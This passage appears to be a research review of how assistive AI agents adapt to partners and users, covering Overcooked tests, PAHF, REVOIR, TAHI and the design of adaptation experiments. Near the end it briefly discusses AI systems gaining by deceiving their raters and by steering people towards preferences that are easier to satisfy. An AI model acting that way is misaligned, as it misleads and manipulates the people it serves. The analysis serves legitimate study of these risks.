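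*Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that the original Overcooked shows players the whole kitchen, so coordination difficulties come only from the partner. In OvercookedV2, the partner may be out of sight for much of a round, so the history has gaps and contains less evidence about the partner.

Adding the partner's actions to the history tested only part of this explanation, because knowing that a partner who is out of view moved left is not very useful without knowing where they were. One of the new layouts measures only 5 × 4 squares, so the player could see nearly all of it, and AD and DPT still averaged less than 1 point. But neither method had trained on that layout, which could also explain the low scores. A better test would give the same methods a full view of the familiar layouts.

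Random players seldom complete a soup, so they seldom lose points for serving the wrong one. An agent that can cook but gets the recipe wrong loses 20 points each time. DPT averaged −23.4 with one family in "test wide", which means it had learned to cook but served more wrong soups than right ones.

DPT may also have lost track of the recipe during a round. It adds a round to its history only when the round ends, so until then it has only the current view of that round. In "test wide", the pots are at the top of the kitchen and the recipe display is lower down, so the display was probably out of view when DPT reached the pots. AD, which updates its history at every step, lost only half as many points there. If this explanation is right, many of DPT's losses came from losing track of the recipe and had little to do with the partner.

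Penalties alone don't prevent adaptation. CooT also lost points for wrong soups in the layout with several recipes, but it still had one of its largest leads over HSP in that layout. However, the penalty there was smaller, and several recipes were always acceptable.

**Training recordings.** ICRL4AHT has far more data than CooT, about 150 million steps for each layout after filtering, but the recordings may not show clearly how to adapt, which AD needs. Each recording covers 146 rounds, while AD's standard history of 500 steps holds only five rounds, too few to show much improvement. The recorded agent also learned from 1,024 games at once, but each recording follows just one, so it leaves out most of the experience behind the agent's progress.

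Longer histories should have helped with the first problem, since 10,000 steps cover 100 of the 146 rounds. They helped only somewhat, so short histories can't be the whole explanation. The second problem is untested, but it matters less for DPT, which learns directly from the fully trained agent's actions.

A system also has little reason to use the history if the best action is usually the same for every training partner. Wang, Chuang and colleagues selected many of their training pairs for differences between the best responses. Jing and colleagues used several algorithms that produce incompatible teammates, but then drew at random from those that scored well enough. Measuring how often the best action changes between training partners would show whether this difference in selection matters.

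CooT keeps the order of events within short stretches of play and adds the last few states of the current round to its input. Both choices may help, and the shuffling test suggests that the first does. But DPT, AD, the recurrent version and AMAGO learn in quite different ways, and all had flat learning curves in ICRL4AHT, so a fault in one particular method is unlikely to explain the flat curves. Neither team tested the other's system, so it is unknown whether CooT would adapt in OvercookedV2.

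Jing and colleagues suggest building systems that explicitly predict what the partner will do. Several of the same researchers tried this in *Towards Foresighted AI Cooperators with LLM-driven Decision-Time Planning* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026). Their system, DTPAgent, uses a language model to predict the partner's next action from examples of the partner's earlier actions. A second language model predicts how the kitchen will change. DTPAgent uses both predictions to simulate possible futures and picks the action with the best estimated result.

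With unfamiliar partners, it generally did better than agents trained on large populations, and its performance improved with more computing time to plan. These tests used the original Overcooked, where the partner is always in view, so they don't show whether explicit prediction would overcome the problems in OvercookedV2.

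## Language-model agents that learn one user's preferences

A language-model agent, which uses a language model to choose actions such as editing a file or buying a product, can ask its user about their preferences, whereas CooT had to work out its partner's from movements around a kitchen. The agent also starts with a good first guess, because its model has learned from text by many people. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) studied 30 people who wrote abstracts or made charts with such an agent. Without adaptation, the agent's first drafts met 66 to 83 per cent of these people's criteria on average.

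*Harness Evolution as Learning* (Gan, Gong and Liu, 2026) describes personal agents such as OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, which already help individual users with messages and recurring daily tasks. Such agents usually store what they learn as written notes, such as "prefers tea when sleepy", and add the relevant ones to the model's input. This is in-context adaptation, but the notes last from one task to the next. Users can also read the notes and correct mistakes, which they couldn't do with the four numbers PALM uses to summarize a person.

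An agent could instead reread its whole history with the user, but models handle long histories poorly. In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the preferences of 100 synthetic users in conversations of up to about 250,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They tested seven models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The models followed preferences less well as the history grew and when users hinted at a preference instead of stating it. With the longest histories, GPT-5 did best when software picked out the five most relevant exchanges for it.

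### Ask, act, then accept corrections

PAHF (Personalized Agents from Human Feedback), which Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) present in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, combines written memory with two ways of learning from the user. It works in three steps:

1. The agent searches its memory for notes about the request. If the request is ambiguous and no note settles it, the agent asks a question and saves the answer.
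2. It acts on the request, the notes and any answer.
3. If the user corrects the result, it updates its notes.

In one example, Kate asks for a drink. The agent's memory is empty, so it asks which drink she prefers, and she says Coke. The next day she is sleepy, and the agent brings Coke without asking. Kate explains that she prefers tea when she is sleepy, so the agent records this exception. On the third day it brings tea, but Kate now prefers coffee and has to correct it again.

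Each time the user answers or corrects the agent, a language model checks whether the reply contains anything personal. The agent ignores replies that don't, such as "Thank you." The model condenses any other reply into a short note and compares it with the most similar existing note. It merges the two if they are similar enough and otherwise adds the new one.

The questions and the corrections deal with different kinds of error. A question helps when the agent knows that it is unsure. It doesn't help when an old note has made the agent confidently wrong, because the agent then sees no reason to ask. Liang, Kruk and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the expected number of mistakes over T tasks is at most about

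K + γT / mᵏ

where K is the number of times the preference changes, γ is the share of tasks that are ambiguous, and k is the number of questions the agent asks on each ambiguous task. Each question has m possible answers and cuts the chance of error to 1/m of what it was. With 1,000 tasks, 200 of them ambiguous, two changes of preference and one four-way question per ambiguous task, the limit is 2 + 200/4 = 52 mistakes. A second question lowers it to 14.5.

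An agent that never learns from corrections can do much worse than one that does. If a user's preference changes once at a random time and only corrections reveal the change, the agent that never learns makes at least 250 mistakes on average in 1,000 tasks.

The proof assumes that users always answer truthfully and that one correction fixes the agent's behaviour until the next change. Kate's exceptions show that the second assumption is optimistic, because learning what she drinks when sleepy doesn't tell the agent what she drinks when cold.

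### Separating first learning from relearning

Liang, Kruk and colleagues tested PAHF with simulated users in two settings. In the household setting, 40 users asked a robot to fetch or put away objects, and the agent chose from four options. In the shopping setting, 20 users wanted a product, and the agent could buy one of three or none. A product was acceptable only if every listed feature was acceptable. The agent could ask at most one question per task.

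The test had four phases. In Phase 1, the agent started with an empty memory and learned from feedback. In Phase 2, it faced new tasks from the same users without any feedback. In Phase 3, the researchers changed the users' preferences and repeated the Phase 1 tasks, so the same request now had a different right answer. Phase 4 tested the updated memory on new tasks, again without feedback.

The table gives the percentage of tasks that the agent completed correctly in the two test phases. GPT-4o was the model in the agent.

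| Agent | Household, Phase 2 | Household, Phase 4 | Shopping, Phase 2 | Shopping, Phase 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| PAHF (both) | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

For Phases 1 and 3, the researchers report learning curves instead of a single score. In Phase 1, the agents that could ask questions did substantially better from the first attempt. In Phase 3, the agent that could only ask questions improved very little, while PAHF and the agent that could only receive corrections recovered quickly and at nearly the same rate. PAHF made the fewest mistakes along the way.

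After the change in the household setting, the questions-only agent scored 9 points lower than the agent with no memory. Its notes were out of date, but it still relied on them and so rarely asked questions.

Having the agent ask questions as well as learn from corrections raised the test scores by only 0.5 to 3.4 points. The main benefit of asking came earlier, when it spared users some of the mistakes the agent would otherwise have had to learn from.

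The scores before and after the change are harder to compare. In the household setting, the agent with no memory improved from 32.3 to 44.8 per cent although it had learned nothing, so the new preferences must have been closer to what GPT-4o would guess. One user, for example, originally wanted herbal tea when drowsy but wanted an energy drink after the change. In the shopping setting, every agent with a memory did much better after the change. The new preferences may have been easier to learn, or a second round of training may have helped.

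A stronger model made better use of feedback in the household setting. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, the Phase 2 score without memory barely changed, at 32.7 per cent, but PAHF's score rose from 70.5 to 82.3 per cent. In the shopping setting, PAHF did slightly worse with GPT-4.1.

The simulated users were unusually helpful. In the published examples, a user whose preference has changed tells the agent both the old preference and the new one. A real person might do the task themselves without explaining the change. Liang, Kruk and colleagues also acknowledge that PAHF has no explicit way to handle mistaken or inconsistent feedback.

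### When a question is worth its cost

PAHF's instructions tell the agent to ask about any preference it can't find in memory, even if a mistake would hardly matter. REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning), from Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, weighs the benefit of a question against the trouble of answering it. When the agent has only one chance to act, it asks if

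V_after − c > V_now

V_now is the expected reward of the best action under the agent's current beliefs. V_after is the expected reward of acting after the user answers, averaged over the possible answers. The penalty c accounts for the user having to read the question and reply.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the user wants tea and a 40 per cent chance that they want coffee. The right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, so V_now is 0.6. With a truthful answer, the agent would know which drink to bring, so V_after is 1. If c is 0.1, asking is worth 0.9, so the agent should ask. If the agent were 95 per cent sure the user wanted tea, acting without asking would be worth 0.95, so it should bring the tea.

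The calculation changes if the user can correct a mistake. Say that bringing the wrong drink and then replacing it costs 0.15 in total. With the original 60 per cent belief, acting first is worth

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.15) = 0.94

which beats the 0.9 from asking. If the mistake cost 0.5 to put right, acting first would be worth only 0.8, and the agent should ask. So the agent should ask before sending an email but can often just draft one.

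An agent that tries only to reduce its uncertainty about the user's preferences will sometimes ask useless questions. If the only tea in the house is green, learning whether the user prefers green or black tea makes the agent more certain but doesn't change which tea it brings.

REVOIR can't calculate these values exactly because a request can have endless possible meanings. Instead, a language model proposes a few meanings and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then predicts how a user who meant each one would answer a question, and estimates how good the resulting action would be.

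Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on cooking tasks in which a simulated user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Using Llama-3.1-70B, REVOIR satisfied 56.0 per cent of new users' preferences. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied about 44 per cent and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR.

Part of REVOIR's advantage came from a better first guess, because this version also saw examples of other users' preferences. Without those examples, it satisfied 49.5 per cent, about the same as an agent that always asked, but with about one eleventh as many questions.

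The researchers also tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions, using several models. In a comparison using the small Llama-3.1-8B, they let the simulated user correct a wrong answer. REVOIR then asked fewer questions, and its total number of questions and corrections fell, while the totals for the other methods rose. Giving GPT-5.4-mini more time to reason was not a good substitute for REVOIR's calculation, because at the higher settings it asked very few questions and its answers improved only a little.

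REVOIR alone would not solve PAHF's problem with outdated notes. If a note makes the agent 98 per cent sure that Kate wants tea, a question can be worth at most 0.02, even if she switched to coffee yesterday. The agent would have to become less sure of old notes over time, much as TALENTS keeps some weight on every style in case its partner changes.

REVOIR also counts the benefit of an answer only for the current task, so it can ask too few questions about preferences that will matter again. In the example with 95 per cent certainty, asking would gain 0.05, less than the 0.1 penalty for asking. If the agent could save the answer for the next ten drinks, the total gain would be 0.5, assuming it had no other way to learn the preference. An agent with a memory should therefore be more willing to ask about lasting preferences than temporary ones.

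### Twenty tasks with real users

PAHF and REVOIR learned from simulated users, but Wang, Gandhi and colleagues tested their method, TAHI (test-time adaptation through human-agent interaction), with real people. Fifteen computer science PhD students wrote abstracts for research papers, and fifteen people with experience in data analysis made charts. Each person completed 20 tasks. In each group, five people worked with an agent that kept notes, five with one that updated its parameters, and five with one that didn't adapt.

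The agent ran on Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, and produced a first draft of each abstract or chart. The person could then send messages, edit the draft directly, change the agent's plan, or correct a list of criteria for a good result. This continued until the person was satisfied or chose to stop.

The agents adapted between tasks in one of two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned the person's actions into notes about preferences and step-by-step procedures. In the second, the researchers trained a small set of added parameters with direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse outputs. This training aimed to make the final version more likely and the first draft less likely.

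The score is the percentage of a person's final criteria that a draft met. The adapted agent's score is for its first draft, written before the person gave any help with that task. The researchers also ran the final agents on 30 new tasks without human help.

| Task and method | Unadapted | Adapted | After the person's help | Unadapted, new tasks | Adapted, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts, notes | 81.7 | 85.4 | 89.5 | 90.2 | 93.5 |
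| Abstracts, parameters | 82.8 | 86.5 | 91.1 | 88.0 | 93.0 |
| Charts, notes | 77.0 | 86.9 | 95.0 | 89.9 | 92.1 |
| Charts, parameters | 69.0 | 81.1 | 93.8 | 86.2 | 91.2 |

Adaptation raised the scores by 3.7 to 12.1 points on the original tasks and by 2.2 to 5.0 points on the new ones. On the original tasks, these gains were about half the improvement that the person's help eventually produced. The largest gain, from 69.0 to 81.1, is a relative increase of 17.5 per cent, although Wang, Gandhi and colleagues report 20.9 per cent.

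These gains are good evidence that an agent can learn something useful from a real person in 20 tasks. All were statistically significant, but the tests compared tasks, and each row covers only five people, so the results could differ with another five. Different people used the two methods, so the table also can't show which works better.

The scoring has weaknesses too. Language models wrote and graded many of the criteria, though on the original tasks people could overrule them. People saw only the adapted agent's drafts, so they may have come to accept some of its habits, which would favour it, or added criteria in response to its particular faults, which would count against it.

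The agent learned more from everything people did than from their messages alone. Using the sessions with the agent that didn't adapt, the researchers made one set of notes from messages and another from all actions. The notes from messages raised scores by 1.1 points for abstracts and 1.6 for charts, while the notes from all actions raised them by 4.1 and 9.2. Someone may move a chart label without ever describing where labels should go.

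In the abstract-writing task, the agents learned over 70 per cent of what people taught them about terminology and formatting, but only a little over 40 per cent of the lessons on framing the problem or choosing which details to include. Unlike a formatting rule, which applies to every abstract, the best way to frame a problem depends on the paper.

### How much of the gain is personal?

An agent that improves while helping one person may have learned that person's tastes, or something that nearly everyone wants. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues compared each person's criteria with those of others who did the same task. They counted a criterion as shared if more than 60 per cent of the other people's lists also covered it. About 69 per cent of the criteria, such as supporting claims with numbers, were shared.

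The adapted agents' success on personal criteria rose by 6.2 to 19.6 per cent. On shared criteria, it rose by 6.1 to 8.8 per cent for charts but by only 0.3 to 1.9 per cent for abstracts. An agent with a better first guess could have made the gains on shared criteria without learning from each user separately.

This suggests that some lessons from one user would help others, but the researchers did not test one person's agent with another person. They did combine what agents had learned from different people in three ways: averaging the trained parameters, merging the notes, and retraining on everyone's data. For charts, all three methods beat the unadapted agent, by 1.1 to 3.3 per cent. For abstracts, averaging the parameters gave a gain of 1.0 per cent, while the other two methods made the results slightly worse.

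In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated the two kinds of learning more clearly. Their assistant, based on the small model Llama-3.2-3B, has to decide when to offer help. They first trained it on the reactions of 1,000 simulated people. It then adapted to each user by adding a vector to the model's internal activity, which shifts its behaviour without changing its parameters.

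Before training, the assistant's timing matched the simulated user's wishes 14.0 per cent of the time. Training on the population raised this to 81.7 per cent, and adapting to the individual raised it to about 87.5 per cent. Population training accounts for about 92 per cent of the total gain. But the untrained model was a very weak starting point, since guessing at random between speaking and staying quiet would be right about half the time. Much of the gain from population training may have come from fixing a consistent error, such as interrupting too often.

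Giving the assistant a user's five most relevant recent interactions improved its timing slightly but made its help worse overall than the untrained model's. The history probably interfered with such a small model's responses. Xuan and colleagues also had 34 people judge the assistant in illustrated everyday scenes. The participants more often preferred the personalized responses, and their satisfaction and trust increased as the assistant adapted over several sessions.

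### When more notes stop helping

Gan and colleagues measured how often an agent broke a user's rules as the number of notes in its memory grew. The agent used Claude Haiku 4.5 to send messages, make payments and manage playlists in simulated apps. A program checked whether it followed each user's rules, such as keeping payments private. With no notes, the agent broke the eight tested rules 77 per cent of the time. The rate fell to 20 per cent with ten notes, but rose to between 25 and 27 per cent with 20 to 150 notes, even though every note concerned one of the eight rules.

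They offer a simple model of this trade-off. A user has d independent yes-or-no preferences, and the agent keeps L notes based on n pieces of feedback, each correct with probability ½ + γ. The expected extra error is then at most

(d − L)/d + L × exp(−2γ² × n/L)

where the first term is 0 once L reaches d, and n/L is rounded down. The first term shrinks as the notes cover more preferences. The second grows because each note has less evidence behind it. With 10 preferences and 200 pieces of feedback that are right 90 per cent of the time, the limit is 0.50 for five notes, 0.02 for ten and 0.82 for twenty.

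This can explain only part of the experimental result, because the researchers filled the longer memories partly by repeating notes, which doesn't spread the evidence more thinly. The repetition may have made the important instructions harder to find.

Gan and colleagues also tested four published methods for updating an agent's memory or checks over 24 tasks. Without any memory, the agent broke the user's five rules 88 per cent of the time. The two best methods ended at about 48 per cent, compared with 7 per cent when the agent received all the rules in writing. But the feedback left out details that the agent needed to follow two of the five rules. If all five rules applied equally often, breaking only those two every time would give a rate of 40 per cent, so most of the remaining errors may have come from missing information rather than poor updating.

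### Preferences that go unmet after the user states them

Even a complete and accurate note may not be enough. Gan and colleagues gave the same model exact written descriptions of five preferences. It followed simple instructions well, always ending text messages with the user's first name when told to and breaking a rule about the format of payment notes only 7 per cent of the time.

It did much worse with three preferences that required counting or tracking past events. The table shows how often it broke each rule after receiving the description, and how much adding software helped.

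| Preference | Description only | With a program that rejects errors | With a program that works out the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a character count to each message | 50% | 38% | 17% |
| Pay with the card the user usually chooses | 78% | 39% | 0% |
| State the total paid to a person so far | 44% | 0% | 0% |

The character count is the clearest case of the agent knowing a preference but being unable to satisfy it, because everything it needed was in its own message. The other two also required information about past payments. For the card, the description stated the rule, but the agent had to work out which card the user usually chose.

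These failures don't show that language models in general can't meet such preferences. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and the agent could act only through a fixed set of functions. An agent that can run its own code could count the characters exactly.

The test is still useful for finding out why an agent keeps disappointing someone. If the agent succeeds when given the preference in writing, it needs a better way to learn about the user. If it still fails, more questions and corrections won't help much, and its designers should give it a better tool or a stronger model. Assistax's care robots, which probably received each patient's preferences as input, may have had a similar problem.

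## How the tests compare, and what each can show

Most tests of adaptation don't check, as Gan and colleagues do, whether a system fails to learn a preference or fails to act on it. The tests also differ in their partners and in what the systems could learn from, so scores from different studies can't be ranked against each other.

| System | Partners in the tests | What changed | When | Start and later performance separate? | Switch tested? | Real people? |
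|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLR-HAC | 100 simulated people | Object-by-place matrix | Mainly across episodes | Yes | Yes | No |
| PALM | Simulated people with unfamiliar targets | Four-number summary, then parameters | Within episodes, then after 25 episodes | Yes, before and after parameter updates | No | No |
| Assistax robots | 625 simulated patients | Nothing | – | – | No | No |
| AssistanceZero | Simulated builder, real players | Network's internal memory | Within an episode | No | No | 16 |
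| TALENTS | 12 artificial players, real players | Weights on known styles | Within an episode | Only in the switch test | Yes | 119 |
| CooT | 10 or 15 artificial players per layout, real players | Record of the last five rounds | Mainly across episodes | Yes with artificial players, no with people | Yes | 36 |
| AD and DPT in ICRL4AHT | 20 scripted players | Record of earlier play | Mainly across episodes | Yes | No | No |
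| PAHF | 60 simulated users | Written notes | Mainly across tasks | Yes | Yes | No |
| TAHI | Real users | Written notes or added parameters | Across tasks | Adapted and unadapted drafts compared | No | 30 |

TALENTS and CooT each had a switch test and a study with real people, but the switches involved only artificial partners. Experimenters can't easily change what a real person wants, though they could hand the controls to someone else without telling the system.

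### How long the person stays

The length of a test can determine whether a fixed or an adaptive assistant has the higher average score. Suppose a fixed assistant scores 70 in every episode, while an adaptive one starts at 55 and gains 5 points per episode until it reaches 85.

| Episodes completed | Adaptive assistant's latest score | Fixed assistant's total | Adaptive assistant's total |
|---|---|---|---|
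| 1 | 55 | 70 | 55 |
| 4 | 70 | 280 | 250 |
| 7 | 85 | 490 | 490 |
| 8 | 85 | 560 | 575 |
| 50 | 85 | 3,500 | 4,145 |

The adaptive assistant is better in each episode from the fifth on, but it takes seven episodes to make up for its poor start. It would look 15 points worse in a test of one episode, but its average would be about 2 points better over eight episodes and 13 points better over 50. Real tests have used these lengths. Each Minecraft player built one scored house with AssistanceZero, while CooT played eight rounds with each person and 50 with each artificial partner.

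People stay for different lengths of time. If one person in five left after every episode, the average stay would be five episodes, and the expected totals would be almost equal, at 350 for the fixed assistant and 349 for the adaptive one. The break-even point is therefore an average stay of about five episodes rather than seven, because the few people who stay for a long time gain a lot.

The more often a person's preferences change, the less time the adaptive assistant has to benefit from what it has learned. If preferences changed every five episodes and each change returned its score to 55, it would earn 325 points between changes, compared with 350 for the fixed assistant. With a change every ten episodes, it would earn 745, compared with 700. This assumes that the fixed assistant still averages 70 and that outdated information doesn't further reduce the adaptive one's performance.

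### Reporting the start and the improvement together

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) shows how to report zero-shot performance and adaptation on one graph. It presents AdA, a DeepMind agent that solves puzzles in a simulated 3D world, where bringing two objects together may replace them with new ones. Some of the rules are hidden, so AdA has to experiment. Each attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The world then resets, but AdA keeps its memory, and its parameters stay fixed throughout.

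The researchers gave AdA between 1 and 13 attempts at each of 1,000 new puzzles and plotted its score on the last attempt. They treated the score with one attempt as zero-shot performance and the rise with more attempts as adaptation. To estimate how well AdA could do with unlimited practice, they trained a version of it further on the test puzzles, then divided each score by that version's score. The graph therefore shows the starting level, the improvement and the remaining gap.

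AdA improved on more than 80 per cent of the puzzles. On its first attempt, it matched an agent that had trained only on single attempts, so learning to adapt had not made its first attempt worse. The trade-off between a good start and later improvement in the example above is therefore not inevitable. Larger networks also helped more when AdA had several attempts than when it had one, so a zero-shot test would have understated their benefit.

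The researchers plotted the same curve for people on 30 hand-designed puzzles. Both AdA and the people improved, and AdA's scores rose at least as steeply on most puzzles. Some people reported that the game lagged, which may have lowered their scores. The researchers therefore drew a second graph that scaled each group's results to its own maximum, to make their rates of improvement easier to compare.

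Tests of assistants could copy this design with two changes. AdA's graph counts only the last attempt, so a failed experiment on an earlier attempt doesn't lower the score. By that measure, the adaptive assistant in the example overtakes the fixed one at episode five, although it is still 25 points behind in total. An assistant's graph should therefore also show cumulative regret. Testers should also score the first few decisions separately, because AdA can already learn from its memory during a first attempt. AdA's problem is easier in one respect, because it receives its reward as input, while a household assistant has to infer what the person wants.

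### Finding out what caused the improvement

A rising curve doesn't show what the system learned, but a tester can find out by rerunning the same trained system with its history erased, with another person's history, and with the true preference supplied.

Suppose a system scores 60 out of 100 with no history, 66 with another person's history, 78 with this person's history, and 90 when given the person's preference directly. The person's own history adds 18 points. Six of these could have come from somebody else's history, perhaps because any history contains information about the task. The other 12 depend on whose history it is. Learning more about the person could add up to 12 more points, raising the score from 78 to 90. The last 10 points require a more capable system, because this one misses them even when given the preference.

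Another person's history can also mislead the AI, so the 12-point difference may include harm from the wrong history as well as benefit from the right one. Testing with histories from several other people would show how much the result depends on whose history is used.

PAHF's no-memory agent comes close to a **history-erased control**, since it uses the same language model without stored notes. CooT's first round with each partner is another version, because CooT's history is still empty. TAHI compares adapted drafts with unadapted ones, which leave out what the agent learned. He and colleagues tested PALM before its parameter updates, but it could still adapt through its summary of recent movements.

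**Another person's history.** PAHF's test unintentionally came close to giving agents another person's history. Liang, Kruk and colleagues replaced each user's entire profile halfway through, so the notes from the first half described what was effectively a different person. In the household tasks, the agent that could only ask questions then did worse than the agent with no memory. The wrong history can therefore be worse than none, although this agent may also have saved some correct notes after the change. CooT also had the wrong partner's history just after each switch, but the paper reports only how long it took to recover.

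A test can compare an assistant with one that is given the person's true preference. In He and colleagues' study, PALM's scores are relative to those of a robot that knew the hidden information. Ordinary reinforcement learning built Minecraft houses easily when it could see the plan, but Laidlaw and colleagues didn't report the same test for AssistanceZero. The Assistax robots probably received the preferences, but there was no comparison in which the preferences were hidden. PAHF includes an agent that always knows the user's preference, but only in its mathematical analysis.

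Wang, Chuang and colleagues compared CooT with a best response trained for each partner. The best response is a different agent, so its scores can't show how well CooT would do if it knew the partner's preference. They do show why raw scores can mislead. In Coordination Ring, the best response earned 140 points with one partner, 40 with another and none with a third.

*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) runs TALENTS and GAMMA in the same kitchen, with the same 27 high-level actions and the same training algorithm, so none of these can explain a difference in their results. But the two systems differ in how they generate training partners and in whether they identify a partner's style during play, and either or both could explain it. Running TALENTS with one randomly chosen style for the whole round would isolate the benefit of identifying the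 style.

### People learn too

With a real person, even the same system with an empty history may score higher in round eight than in round one, because the person has learned the controls and the task and may have found ways to work around the assistant's usual behavior. Only seven of the 36 people in CooT's study had played the commercial version of Overcooked, so many of the others were probably still learning the game.

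Some participants thought that the imitation agent, which had no memory, was learning. One regretted not using that agent's "strategy" of leaving things on the middle table, which suggests that some people expected to do part of the adapting themselves. Another thought CooT was best at the beginning and became confusing later.

Random ordering makes it fairer to compare agents, because each one is tested early with some people and late with others. It doesn't show why scores rise during eight rounds with the same agent. A practice round, as in the Minecraft study, can reduce the effect of people learning the controls and the task.

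An experimenter could separate the assistant's learning from the person's by erasing the assistant's history for half the participants partway through, without telling them. Suppose scores rise from 50 to 80 over eight rounds, then fall to 65 for the people whose assistant lost its history and stay at 80 for the rest. About half of the 30-point rise then depended on the assistant's history, and the remainder probably came from the person's own learning.

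Even this could overstate the assistant's contribution. People used to the adapted assistant may rely on things it no longer does, so some of the fall in their scores would come from their own outdated habits. If their scores recovered quickly while the experimenter kept the assistant's history empty, the recovery would show how much they had to readjust.

### When both sides adapt

A person and an assistant who both adapt can get in each other's way. Suppose the robot puts a bowl on the top shelf and the person wants it at the bottom. Before the next bowl, the robot may switch to the bottom, and the person may decide to go along with the top. If both switch, they disagree again. If the robot switches with probability p and the person with probability q, the chance that they agree next time is

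p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

A fixed simulated person never switches, so q = 0 and the robot does best by always switching. If real people switched 80 per cent of the time, a robot that always switched would agree with them only 20 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for one that never switched. Training with fixed partners could therefore teach a robot to switch too readily when it works with people who also adapt.

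Agreement is also a poor measure of assistance in this example, since it doesn't record which side gave way. The stubborn robot scores well because people stop asking for what they wanted.

The stroke patients who let an adapting robot do most of the lifting are a physical example of this problem. A test of movement accuracy alone would have missed most of the change in their effort.

AdA studied how two partners adapt to each other, using two copies of one agent. The agent trained on both single-player and cooperative puzzles, and the copies then tried new puzzles together. With more attempts, they began to divide the work. In one puzzle, they learned to pass objects over a wall efficiently. On 216 puzzles that one player could solve alone, the pair scored much higher than one copy with a partner that moved at random. This shows that two adapting partners can settle on a good way of working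 together. But the copies had the same training, so they may find it much easier to agree than a robot and a person would.

### For and against fixed simulated partners

Jing and colleagues kept every partner's policy fixed so that any improvement had to come from the agent. With fixed partners, the tester also knows what each partner wants and can repeat a test from the same starting point with and without the history. A simulated partner can also play hundreds of rounds without tiring or learning the game. Tests with people can rarely isolate a single cause as well.

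The drawback is that the results apply to simulated partners, which may behave unlike people, as the reward-trained Minecraft builders did. Laidlaw and colleagues found that an imitation model with memory predicted people better than one given only the current situation. Memory may help because people's actions depend on what happened earlier, or because it lets the model distinguish skilled players from beginners. A simulated partner that responds only to the current state would miss both effects.

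Researchers also decide how much there is to adapt to. Liang, Kruk and colleagues gave PAHF's household users preferences that common sense couldn't predict. In the shopping tasks, they added products with several attractive features and one feature the user would reject. Wang, Chuang and colleagues chose main test partners for CooT that needed different responses. These choices make it easier to detect whether a system can adapt, but they can make adaptation look more valuable than it would be with ordinary users.

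Test partners may also resemble the training partners too closely. Wang, Chuang and colleagues checked this by comparing the actions their artificial players would take in 10,000 situations. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of difference, was 0.331 between training and test partners and 0.298 between a random player and the test partners. CooT's test partners were therefore not near copies of its training partners. But players can act differently and still need the same help, so this comparison can't show how new the problem was for CooT.

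Tests with fixed partners, who never change, are best for showing that a system can adapt at all. If it can't improve with a fixed partner, a rising score with people is weak evidence that it has learned about them. Tests with simulated partners who also learn would be a useful next step. Tests with people can then show whether adapting still helps when the system has to deal with their habits, mistakes and reactions.

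### When the assistant changes what the person wants

Measuring regret or accuracy assumes that the person has a preference the assistant can serve without changing it. Newman and colleagues conclude that an assistant should keep checking a person's goals during the work, because a robot's help can affect what people finally decide. But if the assistant has influenced those goals, checking them again will not show what the person would have wanted without that influence.

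Suppose someone wants dishes sorted by colour, but the robot's camera is poor at telling colours apart, so it places only 70 per cent of them correctly. If it sorted by size instead, it would at first place only 50 per cent correctly. If the person gradually came to prefer sorting by size, that figure would rise to 95 per cent. Sorting by size would then score better than sorting by colour when measured against the person's current preference, but worse when measured against their original one.

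A different person might still prefer sorting by colour but give up moving the dishes. Corrections would become rare in both cases, although only the first person's preference had changed. A robot that treats an uncorrected dish as evidence of success would become more confident in an arrangement the second person dislikes. BLR-HAC learns nothing from uncorrected dishes, so it would avoid this false confidence, but it could not detect the problem either.

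Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove a reason for AI systems to deceive people. A system trained to earn good ratings can benefit from fooling the person who rates it, while an assistant in an assistance game earns reward only for serving the person's true preference. In their Minecraft game, the blueprint stays fixed for the whole episode, so the assistant can't improve its score by changing what the player wants. If it could influence people's preferences, and the reward followed the changed preferences, it would gain by steering people towards ones that were easier to satisfy.

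Always keeping to the original preference isn't a good solution either, because a person may try sorting dishes by size and find that more of them fit. PAHF updates its notes when a user reports a new preference, which is right if Kate has simply started to like coffee. But PAHF doesn't check whether months of being brought coffee helped change her mind. If the agent kept old notes with their dates and a record of what it had offered, Kate or a researcher could at least look for such a pattern.

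An experiment could measure this influence by asking people to load a dishwasher alone, before and after a period of several weeks. During those weeks, some would use an adaptive robot, some a fixed one, and some none. If the robot groups' unaided choices moved closer to the way their robot loads than the choices of the group without robots did, the robots had probably influenced them. If people went back to their old arrangement as soon as they worked alone, they had probably only been putting up with the robot's choices. The experimenter could then ask those whose choices had changed whether they were glad of it.
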